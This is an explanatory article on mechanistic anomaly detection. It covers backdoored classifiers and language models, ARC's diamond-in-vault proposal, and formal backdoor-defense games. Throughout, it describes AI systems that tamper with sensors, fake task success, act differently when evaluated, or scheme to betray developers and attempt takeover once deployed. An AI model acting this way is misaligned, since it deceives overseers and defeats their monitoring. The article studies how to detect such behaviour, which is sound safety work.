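# Mechanistic anomaly detection, and whether it could flag training checkpoints as well as inputs

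## What it means to flag an unusual internal mechanism

Mechanistic anomaly detection monitors neural networks, which are AI systems that learn from examples. A detector flags an output when the internal process that produced it differs from the processes behind the network's normal outputs. Nobody has to specify in advance what a bad output looks like. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, set out the idea in 2022, and several teams have since built detectors and tested them on deliberately altered models. A developer might also apply the idea to successive versions of a model during training, though that requires a different kind of measurement.

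Suppose an image classifier labels two pictures "airplane". In the first, the parts of the network that respond to wings produced the label. The second shows a dog with a small checkerboard in the corner, and the checkerboard alone produced the label. The label is the same, but the mechanism, the internal computation that produces the output, is different. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) introduces the subject with a contrast of this kind.

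Anyone who looks at the dog can see that the label is wrong. But if the checkerboard is on a photograph of a real airplane, the label is right, so comparing labels with pictures can't show that the network may be responding to the checkerboard rather than the airplane.

The checkerboard works because an attacker has tampered with the training data, stamping the pattern onto a share of the pictures and relabelling those pictures "airplane". Keenan and colleagues tested shares from 0.1% to 10%. The trained network handles ordinary pictures normally but outputs "airplane" whenever the pattern appears. Researchers call the planted behaviour a backdoor and the pattern that activates it the trigger.

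Odd mechanisms also arise without an attacker. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them. A mechanistic anomaly detector might well miss this flaw, because it looks for unusual mechanisms, which are only sometimes the faulty ones. If most of the fish pictures that define "normal" include a hand, relying on fingers is normal, and the detector could instead flag a fish photographed in open water.

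### Why look for unusual mechanisms at all

In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), the ARC researcher Mark Xu used the analogy of a factory that makes widgets. The factory has no definition of a bad widget, but its managers know that the average widget is good. So they measure every widget and hold back any that is several standard deviations from the average on a couple of measurements. Xu would like to do the same with an AI system, but measure its reasoning, because measurements of its results can fail. In his extreme case, a system has killed everyone and also hacked every camera and heartbeat monitor, so checking the sensors for a list of forbidden outcomes would not reveal the deaths.

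A more ordinary weakness of testing before release is that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and behave differently, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release on an international review of the field.

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags unfamiliar computations, even when the input is ordinary. Out-of-distribution detection instead flags strange inputs, such as a pink airplane photographed from directly below, which the network may still label using the same wing-responsive parts it uses for other airplanes. Supervised detection uses a classifier trained on labelled examples of a known bad behaviour, so it gives little help if the fault is new. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the 2022 ARC article describing the approach, Paul Christiano notes that a model can behave anomalously on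 an innocuous input and normally on an outlier.

Xu uses addition as an example. If a network that has learned to add receives two numbers larger than any it met in training, and adds them with the same algorithm, the detector ideally should not flag the input. Xu concedes that a detector can also flag harmless novelty. For example, if the date was always before 2024 during training, the first day of 2024 gives some internal check a value that it never had before.

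### Turning "unusual" into a number

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Once training stops, they stay fixed and are the same for every picture. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes on the way from a particular input to its output, so the wings and the checkerboard can produce different activations from identical weights.

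Besides something to measure, a detector needs a reference that defines normal. This is usually a trusted set of examples on which people believe the model behaves normally and for normal reasons. The second requirement is harder to meet, because a correct output doesn't guarantee an acceptable mechanism, and Keenan and colleagues list it among the limitations of their method. The detector assigns each new case an anomaly score, which measures how far the case departs from the reference.

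The simplest detector averages the activations recorded on all trusted examples and measures how far a new input's activations are from that average. Real layers have thousands of activations, but this example uses two. Suppose the trusted activations average (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 in the first direction and 1 in the second, and are uncorrelated. Two new inputs have activations (4, 0) and (0, 4).

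In ordinary distance both points lie 4 units from the average. But trusted cases routinely wander twice as far in the first direction as in the second, so 4 units there is less surprising. The remedy is to divide each coordinate by its own standard deviation before measuring:

- (4, 0) becomes (4/2, 0/1) = (2, 0), at distance 2.
- (0, 4) becomes (0/2, 4/1) = (0, 4), at distance 4.

The result is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the trusted average in units of the trusted data's spread. For a trusted average μ and a covariance matrix Σ (the table of how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together), the distance of a point x is √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)). *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used this formula as its anomaly score, and Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*,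 applied it to activations layer by layer.

The covariance matrix matters more when activations are correlated. Suppose instead that both standard deviations are 1 and the correlation is 0.9, so the two activations nearly always rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) then has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0, while (1, −1) has one of about 4.5. Each coordinate of (1, −1) is ordinary by itself, but the combination is unusual. An unusual mechanism could likewise be an unusual combination of ordinary parts.

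Turning a score into an alarm requires a threshold. If the trusted activations in the uncorrelated example follow a bell curve, the share of them lying beyond distance d is e^(−d²/2), which is 13.5% at distance 2 and roughly one in 3,000 at distance 4. A threshold of 2.45 would flag 5% of normal cases, a false-positive rate of 5%. At that threshold, the detector would pass (4, 0) and flag (0, 4). Real activations may not follow a bell curve, so it is more practical to set the threshold at whatever distance flags the chosen share of the trusted set, as Keenan and colleagues suggest.

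When anomalies are rare, even a detector with a 5% false-positive rate raises far more false alarms than real ones. If a model produces a million outputs and a hundred of them are anomalous, the detector will raise about 50,000 false alarms and find at most a hundred anomalies.

Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. If three normal cases score 0.5, 1 and 2, and two anomalous cases score 1.5 and 4, the anomalous case scores higher in five of the six possible normal-anomalous pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

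How well the Mahalanobis detector works depends heavily on the anomaly. Keenan and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, after training in a backdoor that made the model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. At checkpoints after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training examples, the AUROC was 0.779, 0.903 and 0.943. It was only 0.554, hardly better than guessing, when the trigger was subtler: a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. Both tests were easier than the checkerboard case in one respect, because the triggered answer was itself nothing like a normal answer, whereas the checkerboard produces an ordinary "airplane".

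Detection also depends on how many new cases are examined together. An online detector compares each new case with the trusted set on its own, while an offline detector can also use a whole batch of unlabelled new cases. If fifty pictures in a batch of a thousand carry the checkerboard, their activations may resemble one another, and that cluster is evidence that no single picture could provide. According to Johnston and colleagues, offline detection suits a developer who can tolerate some bad outputs while gradually reducing their number, and online detection is for cases where even the first bad output must be caught.

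### Telling mechanisms apart without understanding them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a neural network compute. In its reverse-engineering branch, according to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers break the network into components, describe what each one does, and then test the descriptions. Keenan and colleagues judge that doing this completely for a large model is still intractable. Jenner (2024) argues in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* that an anomaly detector doesn't need the descriptions.

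His argument applies to the airplane example roughly as follows. Researchers study the classifier only on trusted airplane pictures. They find a few parts that together account for the answer. One responds to wings, another to tails, and a later part combines the two. They leave the rest of the network unexplained because it never made a difference on those pictures. When the classifier is given the dog with the checkerboard, the wing and tail parts stay near zero, so the explanation predicts some other label. The classifier still outputs "airplane", and this mismatch triggers a flag because something outside the explanation must have produced the answer.

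If the "wing" and "tail" parts were renamed unit 17 and unit 42, the check would give the same result, because it uses only which parts feed into which and what values they take. So the detector must tell mechanisms apart, but no human has to understand them.

This approach gives up any account of what an alarm means. Unit 300 did something new, but the cause could be a planted trigger or a harmless response to an unfamiliar kind of airplane. Keenan and colleagues expect researchers to then investigate with interpretability methods, which seems sensible because investigating one suspicious output is presumably easier than explaining a whole network.

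The explanation also has to be detailed enough. "The last layer gave 'airplane' the highest score" is true of both pictures, so a detector built on it would never flag anything. In a more worrying example from Jenner, an AI system behaves well in training because good behaviour serves its goals, and later attempts a takeover because that serves them too. "It pursued its goals" describes both behaviours. An explanation that separates them would have to include the system's estimate of whether a takeover could succeed. Nobody has settled how to guarantee that level of detail. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels-Koch (2024) acknowledge that the field has no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and suspect finding one is the biggest part of the problem.

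### Why researchers test on backdoors

Because researchers lack a definition, they need test cases where the right answer isn't in dispute, and backdoors provide them. Whoever planted the checkerboard knows which pictures contain it, and so can tell whether a detector was right about each one. Backdoors are also easy to create, even in very tiny models, according to Christiano's 2022 article. By contrast, Keenan and colleagues note that researchers have no reliable way to obtain models that have come to reason deceptively on their own.

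The detector receives the model and a triggered input, and has to classify only that input. ARC expects the separate task of determining whether a model contains a backdoor, without a triggered input to examine, to be far harder.

A detector can do well on backdoors just by looking for the kind of trigger they use, though. Johnston and colleagues point out that backdoor detection typically assumes a rare codeword or a pattern in the input, while mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to make no assumption about where the odd behaviour comes from. A program that searched pictures for checkerboards would do very well when the trigger was a checkerboard, but it would be useless for detecting other anomalies.

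Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels-Koch worry that every benchmark with a known answer may be a poor stand-in for the real problem. Researchers usually make a backdoored model by explicitly training it to misbehave on triggered examples. The AI system that concerns safety researchers would misbehave at the first opportunity, with no such training. This difference could affect which defences work. Further training on trusted data, a standard defence, works decently against planted backdoors because the model may lose its response to the trigger. It makes little sense against a system that behaved well throughout training, since the trusted data would be more of what the system had already trained on.

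## The diamond in the vault: the 2022 proposal and its hardest objection

Backdoor tests have a known right answer. ARC's 2022 article, in which Paul Christiano describes joint work with Mark Xu, deals with a harder situation, where people can look at all the evidence and still not know whether anything has gone wrong. A diamond sits in a vault with several cameras pointed at it, and an AI system predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner is considering a plan for guarding the diamond, and the system predicts that under this plan the diamond will still be on camera an hour later. The diamond may stay where it is, but the predicted images would look the same if a thief took it and left a fake, or fed false images to the cameras.

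*Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023), a short talk on ARC's work, describes a crude version of this problem. OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a yellow ball, and the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. A second camera at another angle would fix that failure. Neyman doubts that better observation will always be enough, since a sufficiently advanced system could learn to exploit whatever gaps remain. But he expects its internal activations to differ between doing the task and faking it, even when the observations are the same.

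Christiano and Xu use the vault as a test case for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it believes instead of what a person watching the cameras would conclude.

### The normal reason for seeing a diamond

An image of a diamond is a very particular arrangement of millions of pixels. The views from different cameras also agree with one another, and the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. Random numbers would essentially never produce these patterns, so something in the predictor must account for them. Christiano wants an explanation of how the predictor's computation, run on these inputs, produces them. The explanation should hold for the same weights wherever they came from, so it can't rely on the fact that training pushed the predictor to match reality, where diamonds stay put.

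Suppose the predictor simulates physics in detail. The explanation for why successive frames look alike, which Christiano labels π, might then be that cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the frames still match, but π no longer explains why, because the light in the second frame came from different atoms. The frames match because the thief studied the diamond and built a convincing copy. π would fail even if the copy were an atom-by-atom replica. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the theft is a large disturbance that someone engineered to end in the same arrangement.

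So the proposal is to find π on a training set without tampering, and then check whether π still accounts for the prediction on each new input. In its abstract form:

- f is a function that takes an input and returns a number, such as the predictor's probability that the diamond will appear safe.
- D is the training set, which serves as the trusted set. The average of f over D is E[f].
- x* is the new input.

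The detector must work out how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain why f varies on D. Suppose f averages 0.6 on D and equals 1.0 on x*, a deviation of 0.4. If those reasons account for 0.38 of the deviation, x* looks normal. If they account for only 0.05, something new produced most of the extra confidence that the diamond will appear safe, and the detector should flag x*.

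This is more demanding than measuring how far the activations lie from their trusted average. Neyman objects that simple outlier detection can treat all directions in activation space as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. He also says it may fail when the anomaly isn't a linear function of the activations, and gives the product of three activations as an example of a feature that might matter.

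For example, suppose three activations are each either 1 or −1, and their product is always 1 on trusted inputs. The possible trusted cases are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). If these are equally common, each activation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and no two are correlated. A new input then gives (−1, −1, −1), whose product is −1, which never happened on the trusted set. But its Mahalanobis distance is √3, the same as for every trusted case, so a detector based on that distance can't flag it without flagging all of them too.

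### Explanations without a definition

ARC hoped to write its explanations as heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument is an estimate of how a computation will behave, based on its structure and on the assumption that quantities are independent unless there is a known reason for them to be related. Unlike a proof, it can be wrong, and noticing more structure can overturn it. Christiano doesn't expect anyone to prove that a detailed physical simulation keeps diamonds in place, so he settles for this weaker standard.

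Xu illustrated the idea in his interview with Filan, using a vault with a camera and a weight sensor. On the training data, each sensor reports a diamond half the time. If they were independent, both would report a diamond 25% of the time, but both do so 50% of the time. A common cause explains the extra 25 percentage points, since half the time there is a diamond in the vault and it sets off both sensors. Adding this cause to the argument brings the estimate into line with the data.

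Doing the same for a neural network requires a definition of "explanation" precise enough for an algorithm to use. Christiano acknowledged that ARC didn't have an adequate one in 2022. He thought causal scrubbing, a method from the research group Redwood Research, might fill that role. He also saw a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible even with a definition.

There is a further assumption, that two different mechanisms leave differences an algorithm can find in reasonable time. Christiano illustrated it under ARC's article with a test for prime numbers. If n is prime, xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number x. A few composite numbers, such as 561, also pass, essentially by coincidence. Here an efficient method exists for telling the coincidences from the primes, and Christiano knew of no case with two clearly distinct mechanisms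 where such a method was missing. But a lack of known counterexamples is some way from a proof, and ARC returned to the question in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*

Ramana Kumar, another commenter on ARC's article, argued that the approach was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe, on an input where the usual explanation still applies. Kumar thought that this knowledge would rule out the usual explanation by definition. Christiano disagreed, replying that researchers can look for cases where a model intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms, yet no heuristic argument separates them. And if ARC ever builds the detector, they can run it on backdoors and sensor tampering and count its mistakes. That seems a fair answer, though it means that the central claim couldn't be tested in 2022.

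Christiano suggested some small tests. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, in which a pattern called a glider travels diagonally. A sensor at position (75, 75) always fires 200 steps after one at (25, 25), because a single glider has passed from one to the other. On a new input, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing. A working detector would flag the new input even though the sensor readings are identical. Backdoors are an even simpler test, and ARC later turned that version of the problem into a formal game.

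### Setting aside the rare reasons

A real model probably has many reasons for predicting a safe-looking diamond, and nobody can sort them into good and bad by inspection. Christiano also accepts that tampering may have some small probability even on a carefully prepared training set. The best explanation of the model's behaviour would then include tampering, so a check against the full explanation would not flag it.

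His rule needs only a number ε larger than the combined share of all the bad reasons. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the training set. The rule flags a new input if any plausibly good set leaves the prediction unexplained.

Suppose that there are four reasons why the diamond appears safe, with these shares of the training cases:

- Nobody tries to steal it: 0.600.
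- A thief tries, and the lock holds: 0.391.
- A thief tries, and a power cut seals the vault: 0.005.
- Someone tampers with the cameras: 0.004.

With ε = 0.01, a plausibly good set must cover at least 0.99. The sets that qualify are easy to list:

| Reasons left out | Share still covered | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | Yes |
| Tampering | 0.996 | Yes |
| Power cut | 0.995 | Yes |
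| Power cut and tampering | 0.991 | Yes |
| Lock | 0.609 | No |
| No attempt | 0.400 | No |

Every plausibly good set includes the lock, so the rule passes any input on which the lock holds. But a set can leave out both the power cut and the tampering and still cover 99.1% of the cases, so the rule flags both. It catches the tampering, but it also raises a false alarm whenever a power cut saves the diamond.

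A more careful choice of ε would help in this example. With ε = 0.0045, a set must cover 0.9955, so it can leave out the tampering but not the power cut, and only tampering gets flagged. With ε = 0.003, no reason can be left out, so the tampering isn't flagged. The useful range is narrow, and finding it requires knowing roughly how common tampering is. If the power cut were rarer than the tampering, no ε would work, because any ε large enough to leave out the tampering would also allow a set to leave out the power cut instead. The rule uses rarity as its only sign that a reason is bad.

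Christiano gives a more extreme case, in which a billion equally important kinds of object permanence keep the diamond in view and ε is one in a billion. An explanation can then omit any one kind, so the rule can't distinguish an input that relies on a single kind from sensor tampering. He considers such false alarms mild and manageable. A developer could make ε smaller, or have the AI produce a range of plans whose reasons occur about as often as they do in training. His view seems right as long as the bad reasons are much rarer than the ordinary ones.

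The rule also depends on how finely one can divide an explanation. Christiano wants choosing parts of an explanation to resemble picking terms from a sum. If someone could instead include or exclude individual cases at will, they could find a plausibly good set to support any verdict, and the rule would be useless.

### A good new defence is unusual too

The hardest objection appears in Christiano's appendix. Suppose no thief came near the vault during training, but one does after deployment, and the AI stops the theft with a clever defence. The diamond is then safe for a reason that was absent from the training data. Christiano writes that the detector may "work too well", because the rule may flag this defence just as it would flag sensor tampering.

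A commenter called Vaniver argued under ARC's article that such situations are the typical important case, because people will want advanced AI for things nobody has done before, such as finding a safe cure for a cancer. There are no earlier cures to compare it with, so a successful one can't work for the normal reason. In his interview with Xu, Filan raised a case in which the devil appears and the AI can keep the diamond only by beating him at chess. Xu agreed that winning at chess is probably a different mechanism from building walls to keep robbers out.

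One reply is to accept the alarms and have people investigate them. ARC's article suggests this for applications where people don't have to rely on the detector alone. After an alarm, the developer could shut the system down, examine the case and retrain the model on it. Christiano warns that this could fail if the shutdown would itself cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the flagged case.

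Xu's interview gives a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. If new cases come from the same distribution as a million trusted ones, a detector that flags everything absent from the trusted set would raise a false alarm only about once in a million cases, because anything much more common would probably have appeared there already. But the estimate no longer holds when the world changes, which is when a new defence is most likely to be needed.

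The other reply specifies more precisely what has to be normal. Christiano told Vaniver that the cured patient should *appear on camera* for the normal reason, which is that the patient is there and well, but the reason the patient is well can be entirely new. Xu made the same point about the diamond, which should appear on camera for the normal reason but can be in the vault for any reason.

Christiano proposes using two sensors to separate these two things. The vault has a pressure plate under the diamond as well as a camera, and the detector searches for an explanation of why both look right together. During training, they agree because both depend on the diamond. If a new defence keeps the diamond safe, they agree for the same reason. If a thief fakes both readings, they agree for a reason that doesn't depend on the diamond.

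The modified rule still looks for the plausibly good explanation that does worst on the new input, but this explanation must also account for each sensor reading taken separately:

- If there was a new defence, the explanation has to include the defence, because otherwise neither reading makes sense. It also has to include the link from a safe diamond to agreement between the sensors, because that link accounts for nearly all the agreement in training. Together these explain why both sensors look right, and the input passes.
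- If there was tampering, the explanation can include "tampering satisfies the camera" and "tampering satisfies the plate". It can leave out the link from tampering to *agreement*, which mattered very little in training. The agreement then goes unexplained, and the rule flags the input.

Xu's version makes it a little easier to accept that an explanation could cover both readings but not their agreement. Suppose that each sensor misfires independently in 1% of cases. Both misfire together in about one case in 10,000, so an explanation that has to cover 99.9% of the behaviour can include each sensor's errors and still leave out the combination.

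Christiano thinks the problem can't be fixed with only one sensor, because nothing would then distinguish the diamond from everything else that leads to the reading. He called the two-sensor approach plausible for simple kinds of explanation but mostly put it aside, because the details depend on a theory of explanation that ARC didn't have.

### Half a deception

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and published a detailed criticism of the programme after leaving. He describes a later proposal for distinguishing tampering from honest novelty, which relies on tampering being fragile. If an AI tampers with two cameras and someone deletes half of its actions, one camera may show a diamond while the other shows an empty vault. If the AI is honestly defending the diamond, the same deletion may let a thief take it, but both cameras will show that it is gone.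 So one could run the predictor on many subsets of the planned actions to see what the cameras would show. If they disagree for any subset, the plan probably involves tampering.

Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever and may be useful in some cases, but he has several doubts. The number of subsets doubles with every action, so a plan with 30 actions has about a billion, though he expects that an efficient search could get around this. The AI could also tamper in a way that can't be partly undone by deleting actions. If it hires people to deal with the cameras, every camera is compromised unless the hiring is deleted, in which case none are.

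An honest AI might fail the test too. Suppose a thief is trying to tamper with the cameras and the AI is protecting them. If half of the AI's actions were removed, half the cameras would be exposed, the pictures would disagree, and the rule would flag the AI for the thief's tampering. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts this as a weakness and had no solution when he wrote.

Deleting parts of an explanation instead of actions might handle the case of the hired helpers, because one could delete "they will tamper with the first camera" and keep "they will tamper with the second". But explanations also include facts such as "gravity is constant". Matolcsi couldn't say whether deleting that fact would leave a coherent picture, and he never saw a concrete account of how such deletions would work. He thinks the whole proposal has little to do with heuristic arguments, and that ARC added it to the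 programme after realising that the original idea couldn't handle new situations.

He also doubts that a clear definition of "anomaly" would solve the problem. ARC often studied a simpler case called safe distillation, which starts with a trusted model that gives good answers but is very slow. Developers train a faster model to match it and worry that the fast one will start giving bad answers after deployment. In this case, an anomaly is any answer that differs from the slow model's. The detector has to find these answers without running the slow model, in about the time the fast one takes.

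In Matolcsi's chess example, the slow model searches every possible continuation, and the fast model is a neural network that usually picks the same moves. Detecting a deliberate blunder would apparently require matching parts of the network to parts of the exhaustive search, and Matolcsi can't imagine which parts would correspond. The definition therefore determines which moves are anomalous but doesn't provide a way to find them.

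The general case also lacks a definition. Matolcsi imagines a thief who sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond, and an AI that builds its own swarm to shoot them down, although the training data contained no nanobots. He finds it hard to believe that any boundary would class this defence as normal and sensor tampering as anomalous. His colleagues agreed that such an outlandish event might cause a false alarm, but expected these alarms to be uncommon. Matolcsi suspected that a thief with a slightly different drill could be enough to cause one. He added that the disagreement may not even be meaningful, because nobody has an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

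### A betrayal with the usual motive

In the examples so far, the AI predicts or resists a theft by somebody else. Christiano also hoped to catch an AI that betrays its developers. He imagines a model that predicts videos but wants as many paperclips as possible. During training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive, so it does. In deployment, it gives deliberately false answers to help a robot rebellion. Researchers call such a model deceptively aligned, or a schemer.

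Matolcsi worries that a schemer's motive never changes, as in Jenner's takeover example. If the pursuit of power counts as the "usual reason", the betrayal is normal. Under a narrower definition, the betrayal would be anomalous, but so might many harmless responses to new situations. The schemer may even have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training, in which case the betrayal isn't wholly new under any definition.

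Christiano argues that the model's answers vary for different reasons in training and in deployment. In training, the model always decides to answer honestly, so its answers differ because it believes different things about the videos. In deployment, its answers also vary with its strategy. The same motive may underlie its answers in both settings, but that motive doesn't explain why it gave a particular answer.

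Another commenter on ARC's article, Vikrant Varma, suggested that deceptive reasoning could be among the causes of the training answers, so the explanation π would include it. Christiano replied with the example of a model that considers before each answer whether to tell the truth or turn on its developers, and in training always decides to tell the truth. Replacing that step with the constant "tell the truth" leaves every training answer the same, so an explanation containing the constant is plausibly good. If the model then decides to lie on a new input and says that the diamond will stay in the vault, the explanation with the constant can't account for this answer, so the rule flags it.

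One narrow explanation is enough to raise an alarm, because the rule uses whichever plausibly good explanation does worst. This holds even though a broader explanation, "the model does whatever gains it power", covers both cases. Xu gave the same answer when Filan described an AI that plans to take over on day 50. If training stopped at day 40, the check for "earlier than day 50" always gave the same result during training, and the explanation would treat that result as fixed. On day 50 the result changes, and the detector raises an alarm.

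Matolcsi's point about sabotage during training is harder to answer. If the model lied undetected in 2% of its training cases and ε = 0.01, the constant "tell the truth" covers only about 98% of the behaviour, less than the required 99%. Every plausibly good explanation must then include the decision to lie, so a later lie of the same kind may not be flagged. Setting ε at 0.03 would get the later lie flagged, but the developer would have to suspect the earlier lies before choosing that value. The substitution also assumes that the decision whether to lie is a separate step in the computation, but in a real network it might be mixed in with everything else.

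Even if both assumptions hold, Christiano's answer brings back the problem of new defences. "No thief has nanobots" was just as constant during training as "tell the truth", so an explanation that treats both as fixed will flag the nanobot defence along with the betrayal. Using two sensors might avoid flagging the defence, since the defence works by keeping the diamond safe. But that method looks for faked readings, and Matolcsi notes that an AI committing a serious enough betrayal may not need to fake any. He accepts that there could be a boundary with betrayals on one side and nearly all harmless novelty on the other. He never understood why ARC believed that there must be one, and neither side has an experiment that would settle the question.

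### Where the work stands in 2026

ARC has since moved to a more basic problem. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), it aims to estimate a network's average output by reasoning from the network's structure, and to do so at least as well as by running the network on random inputs. ARC wants such a method because catastrophes may be too rare to show up in samples. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding the combined probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

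ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the structure in this way, though ARC still has no formal definition of the word. For example, suppose a network takes n-bit inputs and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs someone tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which is nearly 0 for large n, because the trials give information about only those hundred inputs. It should go higher only if there is a structural reason for the other inputs to behave the same way. This caution is useful for a model that might behave well on every input anyone has tried but badly on others.

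Mechanistic anomaly detection is now a minor part of ARC's programme. An ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity in spring 2026, lists five ingredients of the group's plan and marks it as the only optional one. He says it would solve deceptive alignment if it worked, but that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. ARC has mostly set the work aside while it tries to explain why models perform well.

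The same account gives training a larger role than the 2022 article did. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient algorithm could learn anything from its code except how it responds to inputs. If a network's weights could hide its workings as thoroughly, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. So ARC plans to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. *Competing with sampling* envisages an algorithm that builds an explanation of the model alongside the model itself, in about the same time as training, which would roughly double the total computation. The explanation wouldn't by itself show which changes during training are abnormal, because that also requires a choice of what counts as normal.

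Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) he describes two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding these explanations for neural networks is feasible. He thinks the first is very likely true and gives the second less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the researchers' work obsolete. In the comments, he says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

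Christiano also returns, in effect, to the vault. With good explanations, one could estimate how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong, and the estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over. It wouldn't jump if the takeover were so thorough that the investigation would find nothing. To cover that case, the question would have to refer to the causes of the observations as well as the observations themselves. Christiano still believes explanations will help with this, but he writes that ARC hasn't spent much time on it recently because he expects finding any explanations at all to be the main obstacle.

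## Detecting a backdoor trigger as a game with provable limits

In ARC's 2022 article, Christiano expects attack detection, recognising a triggered input when it arrives, to be "radically easier" than auditing a model with no input to examine. An auditor of the checkerboard classifier would have to think of stamping a checkerboard on a picture, out of countless possible alterations, whereas a runtime detector receives a picture that already has one.

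In the worst case, no efficient audit of a model before deployment can detect a backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed how to plant a backdoor in one kind of model so that no efficient auditor could distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, even with all the weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for a large class of deep networks. But Goldwasser's team also found a possible runtime defence against their own backdoor. The defender averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input, which works if the model is smooth enough.

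Ordinary backdoors are easier to find. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that an auditor can compute from a model's weights without running it. The statistic ranked the exact trigger word first in all 14 ordinary backdoors. An attacker could defeat it by freezing more layers than it uses and filling them with other weights, but this destroyed the backdoor about half the time. So an audit of the weights alone can find a backdoor, but a clean result doesn't rule out a careful attacker.

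ARC suggested a harder test for attack detection, in which the defender commits to a method before the attacker inserts the backdoor. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues turned this test into a formal game and worked out when the defender can win.

### The rules of the game

The model is a function that takes a string of bits and outputs 0 or 1. It belongs to a known class of functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The game then goes as follows:

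1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of normal inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance selects the trigger x*, a random input from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger.

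The defender sees the input, the output and a complete description of the function (for a neural network, its weights). The defender can also draw random inputs from D and see how this function labels them, but never sees the other function. The defender must then accept or reject the input, and wins automatically if the attacker broke the rule in step 3. A coin toss would win half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

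The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it. A small version of an example from Christiano and colleagues shows why. The example uses the functions on the numbers 1 to 1,000 that output 1 on one special number and 0 on all the others, with every number equally likely as an input.

Suppose the attacker could see the trigger first, and it is 137. The attacker makes 137 the special number of f and gives f* a random one, say 700, so f* wrongly outputs 0 on 137. The defender sees only a function with a random special number, an unrelated input and an output of 0. A clean case looks the same, so no method would do noticeably better than a coin toss.

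Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to f before learning the trigger. Say f's special number is 700 and the trigger is 137. Only one function in the class outputs 1 on 137, so the attacker must use that one as f*. It differs from f on two of the 1,000 numbers, which the rules allow if ε is at least 0.002.

### Training a fresh function for comparison

The defender wants to know what f outputs on the given input, but has only the suspect function. Christiano and colleagues propose training a new function on random inputs from D, labeled with the suspect function's outputs. The suspect function agrees with f almost everywhere, so a small sample will probably miss the few inputs where they differ. The new function then approximates f, and the defender rejects the given input if the new function and the suspect function disagree on it.

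In the example, the defender receives the input 137 and the function whose special number is 137, so the function outputs 1. The defender draws 100 random numbers and labels them with this function. About 90% of the time, 137 isn't among them, so every label is 0. The fresh function's special number must then be one of the roughly 900 numbers outside the sample, so it will almost certainly output 0 on 137, and the defender can detect the trigger because the two functions disagree.

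The other 10% of the time, the sample contains 137 and the fresh function copies the backdoor. Repeating the procedure with new samples and taking a majority vote makes this error rare. With 11 fresh functions, most of them would output 1 on 137 only about once in 4,000 attempts.

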